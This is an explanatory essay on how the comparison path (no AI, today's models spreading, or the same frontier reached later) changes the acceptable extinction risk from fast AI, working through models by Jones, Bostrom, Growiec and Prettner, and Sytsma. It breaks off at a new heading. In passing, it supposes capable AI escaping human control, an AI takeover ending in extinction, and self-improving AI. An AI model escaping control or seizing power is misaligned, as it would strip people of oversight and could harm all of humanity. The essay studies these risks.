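# What slower AI should be compared with: no AI, today's models spreading, or the same frontier reached later

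## Why a judgement about fast AI needs a comparison path

Economists and philosophers have begun to ask how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The possible gains include higher incomes, better medicine and longer lives, but very capable AI could also escape human control and, at worst, end human life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, for example, Jones (2023) asked when accelerating economic growth to 10 per cent a year could justify a risk of human extinction.

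Judging fast AI means comparing the fast path, in which AI development continues at full speed, with a comparison path, in which it does not. Every gain or loss from fast AI is a difference between the two paths, so changing the comparison path can change the verdict even if nobody revises their view of AI.

If work on more capable AI stopped tomorrow for ten years, what would the world lose? The question has some practical interest because the AI company Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing such work, according to Transformer's weekly newsletter (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). A few months later, Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much a halt would reduce growth over one year, five years or longer, and reported having seen no great analysis of this.

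An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. Suppose income per person is 100 today and grows by 10 per cent a year on the fast path, reaching 259 after ten years and 673 after twenty. If a halt meant that AI added nothing and income grew by 2 per cent a year, income would be 122 after ten years and 149 after twenty. The halt would then cost more than half of the fast path's income in year ten, and the gap would keep widening. But a halt to new models would not remove the existing ones. If wider use of today's models added 5 per cent to income over the decade, income under the halt would instead be 128 and 156, and the loss would be slightly smaller.

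If development resumes after the ten years, the same models arrive a decade late. Leaving aside what today's models add in the meantime, income is again 122 in year ten, but it reaches 316 in year twenty. The fast path passed that level soon after year twelve, so the halt delays income growth by about eight years. The lag is shorter than ten years because ordinary growth continued during the halt, and on these assumptions it never gets any longer.

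People who disagree about pausing AI may have different alternatives to fast AI in mind. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens stopping AI to halting technology itself, because AI able to replace human labour would eventually supply nearly all growth. The alternative there is an economy that never gets such AI. Guthmann considered a different one, in which the training of new frontier models stops but people keep adjusting the existing models, improving the software around them, running them more cheaply and reorganising companies to use them. Both could be right about what would be lost under the alternative they describe.

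### What AI can do and how much people use it

The comparison path for fast AI is its counterfactual, which means what would have happened otherwise. For example, a worker who leaves a job paying 50,000 for one paying 60,000 earns 10,000 more than before. But if the old employer was about to raise the salary to 55,000, the move adds only 5,000.

It is easier to describe a comparison path if we separate what AI can do from how widely it is used. The frontier is the capability of the best AI models at a given time. If the best model completes 70 of 100 test tasks and a new one completes 80, the frontier has moved. Diffusion is the spread of existing technology to more users, firms and tasks, along with the reorganisation that makes it productive. If a thousand more firms adopt the old model, that is diffusion, and the frontier has not moved.

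The two can run at different speeds. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites an index from the company Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI tools. In August 2026, 56.1 per cent of businesses had adopted AI, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month. Frontier models handled 45 per cent of the text that these businesses processed with AI, and cheaper, standard models handled the rest.

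*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates how widely AI is used from what it can do. It calculates the direct productivity gain from AI by multiplying three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people actually use it, and the gain from each use. The starting values for mid-2026 are 14 per cent for the first number and 10 per cent for the second, so AI takes part in 1.4 per cent of all work. If the second number rose to 60 per cent and the others stayed the same, AI would take part in 8.4 per cent of all work, and the productivity gain would be six times as large without any improvement in the models.

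### Level effects and growth effects

Trend growth is the growth we would expect from past experience, without any new acceleration. For the United States it is about 2 per cent a year per person, the average Jones gives for the past 150 years. At that rate, income per person doubles in 35 years.

A technology can raise income above trend through a level effect, which is a one-off permanent increase, or a growth effect, which is a lasting increase in the growth rate. Two economies might both start with an income of 100 and a trend growth rate of 2 per cent a year. The first grows 1 percentage point faster than trend for five years and then returns to the trend rate, while the second grows 1 point faster permanently. Their incomes are identical for the first five years, but after 35 years the first has reached 210 and the second 281, compared with 200 on trend alone.

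Level effects can still be worth a great deal. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy considers a single year in which American income per person grows by 2.1 per cent instead of 2. Growth then returns to its old rate, but income stays 0.1 per cent higher in every later year. The first year's gain is only about $90 a person, but Clancy values the whole effect, with a matching gain in health, at about $1.2 trillion.

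Diffusion tends to produce effects of this sort. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fade as firms run out of profitable new uses. GDP would be 1.5 per cent higher in 2035, and 3.7 per cent higher in 2075, than without AI. Growth would return almost to trend, remaining a little under 0.04 points higher because the sectors most exposed to AI are also growing faster. The projections are based on studies of early AI tools and leave out any effect of AI on innovation, the likely source of a lasting rise in growth.

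Even faster innovation need not have a growth effect, however. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. They also leave out some of the feedback by which better AI speeds up AI research, and consider their innovation effects a likely lower bound. It is therefore partly an open question whether fast AI would have a level effect or a growth effect, and the same question applies to the comparison path if it reaches the same capabilities later.

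### The candidate paths

Each path in the table combines an assumption about the frontier with one about use. On a frozen-capability path, the best models never become more capable than today's. Use also stops growing in the strict version, but today's models keep spreading in the version with continued diffusion.

| Path | Capability of the best models | Use of AI | Later growth of income |
|---|---|---|---|
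| Fast path | Keeps rising at full speed | Spreads, with ever better models | Above trend for as long as the gains last |
| No-AI path | AI adds nothing | AI adds nothing | Trend growth throughout |
| Frozen-capability path, strict version | Stays at today's level | Stays at today's level | Trend growth, from an income that includes the gains so far |
| Diffusion path | Stays at today's level | Keeps spreading and improving | Above trend for a time, then back to trend if the effect is a level effect |
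| Delayed-frontier path | Matches the fast path, a stated number of years later | Today's models can spread during the wait, later ones after it | At or somewhat above trend during the wait, then as on the fast path |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of a single AI laboratory and assumes that a delayed laboratory reaches every capability milestone the same number of months later than it would have at full speed. Real delays might be less regular. If progress ran faster after the wait and recovered some of the lost time (catch-up), the loss would be smaller.

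The table has no row for the static present, which assumes that today's income, health and technology would never change. This comparison ignores even trend growth, but it is easy to use by mistake because "better than now" sounds like a measure of gain.

Published estimates usually assume one of these paths. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the plain-language companion to the paper by Korinek and colleagues, gives three scenarios in which American GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 per cent higher than in an economy without AI. A reader who wanted to estimate the GDP lost to a halt in 2026 would need to compare these scenarios with an economy that still had the models of 2026.

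### From incomes to values

Economists adjust incomes for when people receive them and how much good the money does, because a decision should depend on both as well as on the amounts.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 2 per cent a year, well-being fifty years from now counts for 37 per cent of the same amount today. One reason to discount is that people may not live to enjoy the benefit. Another is what Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as pure time preference, which means caring less about what happens later. If AI would bring a constant benefit for ever, the ten-year halt would remove 18 per cent of the benefit's value at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only 5 per cent at a rate of half a per cent. Cancelling AI would remove all of the value whatever the discount rate.

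The other adjustment is for diminishing returns to income. Jones says in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that an extra thousand dollars is "really valuable when you're poor and less valuable when you're ...". Economists represent this with a curve relating well-being to consumption, and a lot depends on how quickly the curve flattens. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Other curves have a ceiling. On one that Jones uses, with death at zero, a year of life is worth 6 at today's American standard of living, 6.5 at twice that standard, 6.9 at ten times, and never more than 7.

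Trend growth doubles consumption in about 35 years without AI. On the curve with the ceiling, that doubling delivers half of the yearly improvement that unlimited consumption could bring. This ceiling does not limit the gains from longer lives, so Jones treats them separately.

### The decision rule and the risk cutoff

Let the value of a path be the well-being of everyone on it, added up over time with some choice of discount rate and curve, on a scale where extinction counts as zero. Let δ be the one-time probability that the fast path ends in extinction at the start. The world then gets the full value of the fast path with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise nothing. The fast path is the better choice if

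(1 − δ) × value of the fast path > value of the comparison path.

Jones states this rule with an economy without AI on the right-hand side, but any other comparison path can take its place. The risk cutoff, δ\*, is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Dividing both by the value of the fast path gives

1 − δ\* = value of the comparison path ÷ value of the fast path,

and therefore

δ\* = 1 − (value of the comparison path ÷ value of the fast path).

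If the fast path is worth 100 and the comparison path 90, the cutoff is 10 per cent. A planner who follows the rule accepts any smaller risk of extinction and refuses any larger one.

The rule leaves the unit of value open, and Bostrom first applies it to years of life. He assumes 40 remaining years without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 with it, which puts the cutoff at about 97 per cent. That calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom then points out that the real alternative may be to launch it later, in which case the question is how long to wait.

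Bostrom also objects to treating the alternative as a "risk-free baseline", since people still die of disease and old age, and other technologies bring dangers too. The rule still works if the comparison path's value includes these risks. If the path worth 90 carries a 5 per cent chance of immediate extinction from some other cause, its value drops to 85.5, and the cutoff for the fast path rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. A delayed-frontier path needs the same adjustment, because AI that arrives late may still be dangerous.

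A better comparison path always lowers the cutoff if the value of the fast path stays the same. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of Jones's paper, found a related effect: allowing for ordinary growth outside the period of AI use weakened the case for accepting high risks. In the example, raising the comparison path from 90 to 95, an improvement of less than 6 per cent, halves the acceptable risk from 10 per cent to 5. A small mistake about the comparison path matters more when the two paths are close in value, and if well-being has a ceiling not far above today's level, income gains alone cannot make the difference large.

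## Comparing with a world that has no AI

Jones compares fast AI with an economy that never adopts it. He released the paper as a working paper in 2023 and published it as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In the first of its two models, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries some risk of extinction each year it runs. In the second, which produces the risk cutoff, the planner either adopts AI for good or never adopts it, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption.

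### How Jones calculates the cutoff

The calculation starts with the value of a year of life. For a person whose consumption is c, that value is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Economists call this form constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As γ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic. When γ is above 1, the curve has a ceiling at the constant ū. The other term is then negative, so without ū every life would count as worse than death, which has a value of zero.

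Jones sets ū from evidence on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. In the United States, this evidence implies that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, ū has to be 7 and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, the curve with a ceiling described earlier.

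The next step adds up these values over everyone alive, now and in the future. Let N₀ be the starting population, c₀ starting consumption per person, g its growth rate, b the birth rate, m the mortality rate and ρ the discount rate. When γ is above 1, total welfare is

U(g, m) = N₀ū ÷ (ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)] × 1 ÷ (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from the start. The second is negative and measures how far people fall short of that ceiling. Growth shrinks the shortfall, so g appears only in the second term. Mortality appears in both, because death removes all the value of a person's later years, however rich that person would have been.

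Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and that 1 per cent of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1 per cent, so adding mortality gives an effective discount rate of 2 per cent. For γ = 2, welfare per member of the starting population is

without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

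with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Growth five times as fast makes the future only about 5 per cent more valuable, because today's consumption already provides most of the value of life and trend growth provides part of the rest.

Jones repeats the calculation for other curves, for an AI that also halves mortality, and for a singularity, which here means that consumption becomes infinite at once. These are the resulting risk cutoffs:

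| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The level of risk the planner accepts depends heavily on the choice of curve. With a nearly logarithmic one, the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 10 per cent growth. At γ = 3, the planner would refuse a 3 per cent risk even in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because, at γ = 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity.

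Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption. On the curve for γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a cutoff of 10 per cent for the same AI, about twice the average American's.

Longer lives change the answer more than higher incomes do. If AI cuts mortality from 1 per cent to 0.5, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, the effective discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent, and the total with AI rises from 341.7 to 458. This raises the cutoff to 29 per cent. On the no-AI path, however, people grow steadily richer but mortality stays at 1 per cent for ever, because medicine never lengthens their lives. The 29 per cent cutoff therefore depends on treating every future improvement in life expectancy as a benefit of AI.

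Giving more weight to the distant future widens the gap between these two results. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. For a singularity with γ = 2, the cutoff then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose and much of it would have been rich anyway. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff instead rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because many more people get the longer lives.

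Jones cautions that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024). The growth rates and the halving of mortality are assumptions chosen to give AI a great deal of credit, and the cutoffs show what would follow from them.

### Why ordinary growth matters

The singularity case leads to a formula short enough to show what the no-AI path contributes. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption,

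δ\* = 1 ÷ [1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1 ÷ [1 + (γ − 1)g₀ ÷ (ρ − b + m)],

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first factor is one-seventh. This is the share of the ceiling that people have not yet reached, and so the most that any amount of consumption could add. The second factor is the part of this gap that ordinary growth leaves open.

When ordinary growth is 2 per cent, the second factor is one-half, which gives the 7.1 per cent cutoff in the table. With the same AI, the cutoff would be 9.5 per cent if ordinary growth were 1 per cent, and 4.8 per cent if it were 4 per cent.

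Jones's first model has no ordinary growth, so consumption stops rising once the planner switches the AI off. Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma* adds growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 per cent growth from AI and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another case, the added growth leads the planner not to run the AI at all. The change is smaller where AI brings much faster growth, because 2 per cent a year adds little to an economy that is already very rich.

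### Bostrom's choice between now and never

Bostrom's go/no-go model, the source of the 97 per cent cutoff, counts only the years of people alive today. The 40 years they have left without superintelligence are roughly global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years come from assuming that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

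The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let x be the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone, m₀ and m₁ the yearly mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life in each period. A launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

The result depends heavily on how far medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the cutoff would be 33 per cent with no change in the quality of life. If it halved mortality, the cutoff would be 50 per cent. Jones reaches the same figure in an example with no discounting, a fixed number of births each year, and AI that doubles lifespans. Both models compare AI with never having it, so most of the gap between 4.9 and 97 per cent comes from differences in the assumed health benefits of AI and the value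 given to later years.

On the assumptions of Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97 per cent. Bostrom has rejected the reading that a 97 per cent risk would therefore be acceptable. The calculation ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that the thousandth extra year of life is worth less than the tenth. Bostrom adds some of these considerations in later models, which also let the launch date vary.

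The models of Jones and Bostrom also assume that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but humanity survives in the second. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, and that taking this view would lower the cutoffs.

### A world without transformative AI

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a world run by transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, with one in which such AI never arrives. In the second world, which the paper calls "more of the same", human thinking remains the bottleneck in production, there is no risk of extinction from AI, and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year, a rate based on historical data.

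People in this world still use narrow AI, which is built for limited sets of tasks. Growiec and Prettner accept that these systems could raise growth, but they also expect ageing populations and diminishing returns to research to slow it. They do not model either effect separately, so their calculation uses a no-AI path with slightly slower growth than Jones assumes, although the world they describe keeps today's AI. Using 1.75 per cent growth in Jones's model would raise the cutoff for γ = 2 only from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent.

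Their cutoffs are nevertheless far lower. In their main example, transformative AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and the equivalent of γ is 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The cutoff is 45 per cent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 per cent at γ = 2.

In the same example, Growiec and Prettner also find that the planner would go ahead even if an AI takeover were certain to lead to extinction, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the same result in another form, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent everything after year 196 carries about 0.28 per cent of the total weight.

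The very low cutoffs come mainly from the high value the model places on life today. The model sets well-being at zero when consumption is at subsistence level, and the published cutoffs imply that people now consume around 47,000 times that much. At γ = 1.5, they would already have more than 99 per cent of the well-being that consumption could ever provide, and a year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence behind Jones's figure of six. If Growiec and Prettner used six and kept their other assumptions, the cutoff would be about 16 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. Their result is therefore not evidence that the world without transformative AI is unusually attractive.

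They differ from Bostrom on the dangers of that world. In their model, a constant risk of extinction from other causes adds to the discount rate, and they think this risk is small. If natural hazards were the only threat, humanity could expect to survive at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in their view AI without a guarantee of safety could shorten it to decades. Bostrom emphasizes the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly from causes that superintelligence might remove. A world without advanced AI can therefore look fairly safe for humanity as a species even though everyone now alive would die in it.

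### What speaks for a no-AI path

Measuring the value of AI as a whole requires comparing it with a world that has none. If the alternative keeps some AI, the benefits of that AI appear on both sides and cancel out. A no-AI baseline also lets us compare different kinds of AI on one scale. For example, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) models one future limited to assistive tools and another with autonomous agents. Comparing the two directly would show what autonomy adds but would leave out the benefits they share.

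The no-AI path is also the easiest to specify. Jones needs only a mortality rate and a growth rate, which is trend growth, and doesn't have to guess how quickly firms will adopt today's models, how long a pause will last or whether researchers will make up the lost time afterwards. Any of those guesses could be wrong by enough to change a cutoff of a few per cent.

This comparison best fits a policy of permanently giving up advanced AI. If a treaty ended its development for good, the gains would never arrive, so all of them should count as losses. According to the summary of Jones's 2023 talk by Markus Academy (2023), an online lecture series at Princeton, the prospect of such gains distinguishes AI from nuclear technology. However, there are few clear proposals for giving up advanced AI permanently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly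 kill everyone, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The comparison may still be useful at the end of such a delay. Jones says that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once research can lower it no further. Waiting longer would then not make AI safer, so the planner's choice would be close to one between adopting AI and doing without it.

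### The AI that already exists

One objection to this comparison is that nobody can choose a world without AI any more. Capable models are already in wide use, and some developers have published their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using the model even if the developer closes. Stanford GSB Insights, presenting Jones's results in 2024, described a rush "toward a future where AI can’t be turned off".

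If a government halted the training of more capable models, people could still use existing ones for translation, programming help and drug research. Treating the halt as a world with no AI would wrongly count these benefits as lost. This would overstate the losses from a halt, and the error grows as existing models become more useful.

A defender of the no-AI comparison can accept this and still use the comparison to set an upper limit on the acceptable risk. If today's models do more good than harm, a world that keeps them and avoids the dangers of more advanced AI is worth at least as much as a world with no AI. The loss from giving up fast AI is then no larger than in the no-AI comparison, and the acceptable risk is no higher. On Jones's assumptions, with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, a planner who put the risk at 8 per cent could reject the fast path without working out what today's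 models are worth, because the cutoff against a world with no AI is 4.9 per cent. A planner who put the risk at 3 per cent would need to work that out, because the cutoff against a world that keeps today's models might be below 3 per cent.

The acceptable risk from going fast could be higher than 4.9 per cent if the slower path is worth less than a world with no AI. Existing models could do more harm than good, for instance by helping people make weapons. A slower path might also lead to the same dangerous AI some years later, with no reduction in the risk, so the planner would be comparing one gamble with another.

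## Comparing with today's models spreading through the economy

A world that keeps today's models can differ a lot from a world without AI. How much depends on what "frozen" allows.

### Three versions of frozen capability

In the strict version, neither the models nor their use changes. A hospital whose doctors draft letters with a language model keeps doing so, and a neighbouring hospital without one never gets it. This is hard to imagine, because a government would have to stop people from buying existing software or finding new uses for it. The strict version is mainly useful for separating the value of AI's present use from the value of its future spread. Comparing it with the no-AI path gives the first, and comparing it with the diffusion path gives the second. Anyone who uses the strict version to measure the losses from a halt wrongly assumes that the halt would also stop today's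 models from spreading.

If today's models keep spreading, the neighbouring hospital gets the model too. Software firms connect it to patient records, and both hospitals rearrange their work so that doctors check letters instead of writing them. The model then saves far more time than before, even though its medical knowledge hasn't changed.

In a looser version, developers stop making general-purpose models more capable but continue to train specialised systems, for example to read scans or predict how a drug will bind to a protein. The hospitals then get better AI every year for some of their work, although the general frontier has not moved.

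Even careful work blurs the boundaries between these versions. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a scenario called Progress Stalls, in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Developers have still made them easier to use and built them into more applications, and adoption continues. The cause could be a technical limit, a fall in investment or a policy that stops development, intentionally or not. The OECD compares this to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while air travel kept growing for decades.

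The OECD treats both variants of the scenario as stalled progress, although AI gets somewhat better in each. In one, systems improve at narrow problems such as coding, mathematics or materials design. In the other, developers train existing kinds of model to monitor their own work more reliably, which makes the models better agents for simple computer tasks. Each variant raises one ability from level 2 to level 3 on a scale where level 5 is roughly human.

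Development did not stall in 2025, so a halt today would preserve more capable models than those in this scenario. Anyone who describes a frozen-capability path has to say when the freeze begins, because a later freeze makes the comparison path more valuable.

### What could still improve during a halt

AI systems could still improve a lot under the halt that Guthmann describes. In this scenario, developers publish the weights of leading models such as Fable and Astra, or an openly available model reaches the same level a year later. Teams could then fine-tune the models by training them a little further on new examples. They could also improve the interfaces through which other programs use a model, and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with instructions, tools and memory. Engineers could cut costs by storing and reusing earlier computations.

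Some of these activities would also make AI more capable. As a rough limit, Guthmann suggests letting each team spend up to 1% of the original training computation on fine-tuning each year. A hundred teams at that limit would together use as much computation each year as the original training run. If they worked separately on different products, the frontier might stay roughly where it was, but it might advance if they could pool their allowances or build on each other's results.

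Lower running costs have a similar effect. If an answer costs half as much to produce, a user can get two attempts for the same price and keep the better one, or let the model work on the problem for longer. The system then solves more problems with the same weights. Guthmann asks about growth in capabilities as well as GDP, which makes sense only if capabilities would keep growing somewhat.

An actual law might allow still more progress. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that a campaign for a pause could end in a temporary ban that covers only large training runs. Developers could still improve their algorithms, buy more hardware and do more post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. Under such a ban, a frozen-capability path would understate the gains from AI. It would understate the danger too, since a model that improves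 in these other ways can still become harder to control.

### The case for halting only some kinds of AI

One argument for the looser version starts from the claim that only a narrow part of AI development is dangerous enough to stop. On this view, the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. A halt would cover automated AI research, the design of AI hardware, and training models to pursue long-term plans across many areas of life. It would still allow coding assistants for ordinary business software, systems that prove theorems, and specialised science models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

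Such a halt could even speed up other uses of AI for a while. Models become good at the tasks developers build data and training exercises for, which takes money and skilled labour. If the leading companies now devote much of both to automating AI research, a halt would free these resources for biology or materials science. It would also free computing power. Without a halt, companies racing towards self-improvement might outbid everyone else for chips, making it harder for hospitals and universities to run AI.

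Supporters of this argument expect large gains from specialisation. They guess that a developer who spent a frontier model's whole budget on biology could make the model 10 to 100 times better in that field without using more computation. No experiment supports that figure. The freed resources might also go elsewhere, because investors who fund AI companies in the hope of very general systems may not want to pay for a biology model.

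Even on this argument, the advantage would not last. General models would be less intelligent than on the fast path, and progress in other fields would eventually fall behind, though perhaps later than people expect. Income and health would therefore be better under the halt at first, but better on the fast path later. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the first five years account for only about 9 per cent of the total value of a benefit that lasts for ever, so a small early advantage would do little to make up for a permanent halt. It could offset much more of the loss from a five-year halt, because development might resume before the fast path had pulled ahead.

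Supporters of a narrow halt also concede that it would be harder to enforce than a simple ban on building large computing centres, which is hard to evade and removes the hardware that large training runs need. Under a narrow halt, inspectors would have to continually monitor which data and exercises go into each large model. Developers could argue that exercises in AI research also help a model do biology, and so end up with the general system the halt was supposed to prevent. But companies would have less reason to cheat if they could still earn a great deal from specialised products. A biology model could help someone design a dangerous virus, though supporters think existing laws and institutions can handle that risk.

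### A model of tools and agents

The two futures that Sytsma modelled for the research organisation RAND start from the same economy in 2025. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs without supervision and make copies of themselves. The model is calibrated to the United States but is meant to represent rich economies in general.

Output in Tool World depends on the stock of machines and buildings, K, the level of technology, A, and the number of human workers, L:

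output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65.

AI does not appear in this formula and affects output only by helping researchers improve technology. Each researcher with AI tools does the work of 1 + ψ researchers without them. Sytsma draws ψ from a range of 0.1 to 0.9, so the tools make these researchers 10 to 90 per cent more productive.

In Agent World, AI agents also work alongside people. If N is the number of agents and each does the work of ω people, the formula becomes

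output = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65.

Each agent can do the work of 1 to 10 people in production and 1 to 20 in research. The number of agents depends on how much hardware each one needs and on investment in computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP. Starting between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the hardware as computing gets cheaper. In Tool World, the economy remains constrained by the human workforce.

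Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with a different random choice of the uncertain values. The growth rates here are for the whole economy, including population growth:

| World | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045, with no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

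On average, the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large in 2045 as the economy with tools. A few simulations with explosive growth raise this average. If the two economies grew at their median rates, the one with agents would be only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2 per cent of the simulations, the economy with agents is slightly smaller because the agents are inefficient and have too little computing power.

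The result depends mostly on a few assumptions, above all how much hardware an agent needs. The gains come mainly from replacing nearly all human researchers. Growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but 25 or more percentage points faster by 2045 when they make up at least 90 per cent. An economy that allowed only a limited number of agents might therefore get little of the gain.

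Agent World also assumes that its agents are safe and can substitute perfectly for people, and that displaced workers find other things to do without disruption. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits. The simulations include Agent Worlds that grow slowly, but none in which agents cause a catastrophe.

### How large a safety benefit would justify tools

Sytsma calculates how much Tool World would have to offer in safety, stability or other benefits to make up for its lower output until 2045, rather than including a probability of extinction in the model. The answer depends on γ, which measures how much a planner dislikes uncertainty about the size of the economy. The benefits would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP at γ = 0.5, 2.2 times at γ = 2, and 1.2 times at γ = 10. More cautious planners require less because much of the gain from agents comes from a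 few very successful simulations.

We can translate these amounts into a risk of death. Sytsma puts 1.2 times GDP at about $32 trillion. If an American life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses, then 340 million are worth $3,400 trillion. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance that all of them die is worth $34 trillion, enough to justify Tool World for the most cautious planner. For the least cautious, Tool World would have to avoid a risk of about 2.2 per cent.

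These thresholds would be higher over a longer period. Sytsma uses a discount rate of 8 per cent, at which a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. He also stops counting that year, when the gap between the two economies is widening fastest. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the required benefit would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, which converts in the same way to avoiding a risk of about 2 to 6 per cent. These thresholds should be compared with the reduction in risk from choosing tools, which excludes any danger that remains in Tool World.

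Sytsma also estimates the value of getting self-copying agents a year earlier, but that is a question about timing within Agent World.

### Is Tool World a frozen-capability path?

Tool World resembles frozen capability in one respect. The help AI gives researchers is set at the start of each simulation and never increases, as if nobody improved the tools after 2025. In a model where new ideas become harder to find, a fixed amount of help speeds up growth only temporarily.

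However, the tools can improve beyond those of 2025, since the range for ψ covers existing and near-term tools and leaves room for future gains. Sytsma describes Tool World as a continuation of existing AI development, with powerful but narrow systems under human control. It excludes autonomous systems, whereas a frozen-capability path excludes anything developed after a given date. A better tool invented in 2035 would therefore be allowed only in Tool World, and an agent that already works without supervision today would be allowed only on a frozen-capability path. Sytsma acknowledges that early forms of autonomy already exist, so a halt to new models would leave the world with some agents as well as tools.

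Tool World also leaves out the most familiar benefits of diffusion. AI can affect output only through research in this model, so output does not rise if a bank's staff use today's AI to answer letters twice as fast. All researchers receive the same help, so the tools do not spread gradually from one laboratory to another.

Arnon's projections have nearly the opposite gap, because they include the direct use of AI at work but not its effect on innovation. As a rough check, we can assume that the gain from direct use in 2045 lies between Arnon's 1.5 per cent for 2035 and 3.7 per cent for 2075. If this simply adds to the 3 per cent gain in Tool World, GDP in 2045 would be roughly 4.5 to 7 per cent higher than without AI.

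Even with the higher figure, average GDP in Agent World would be about three and a half times as large. If today's AI adds only a few per cent to GDP over twenty years, it hardly matters whether we compare fast AI with the spread of existing tools or with no AI at all. The choice becomes important only if existing AI can do much more than these models allow for, or if the gains from fast AI are much smaller than in Agent World.

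### Electricity in 1880

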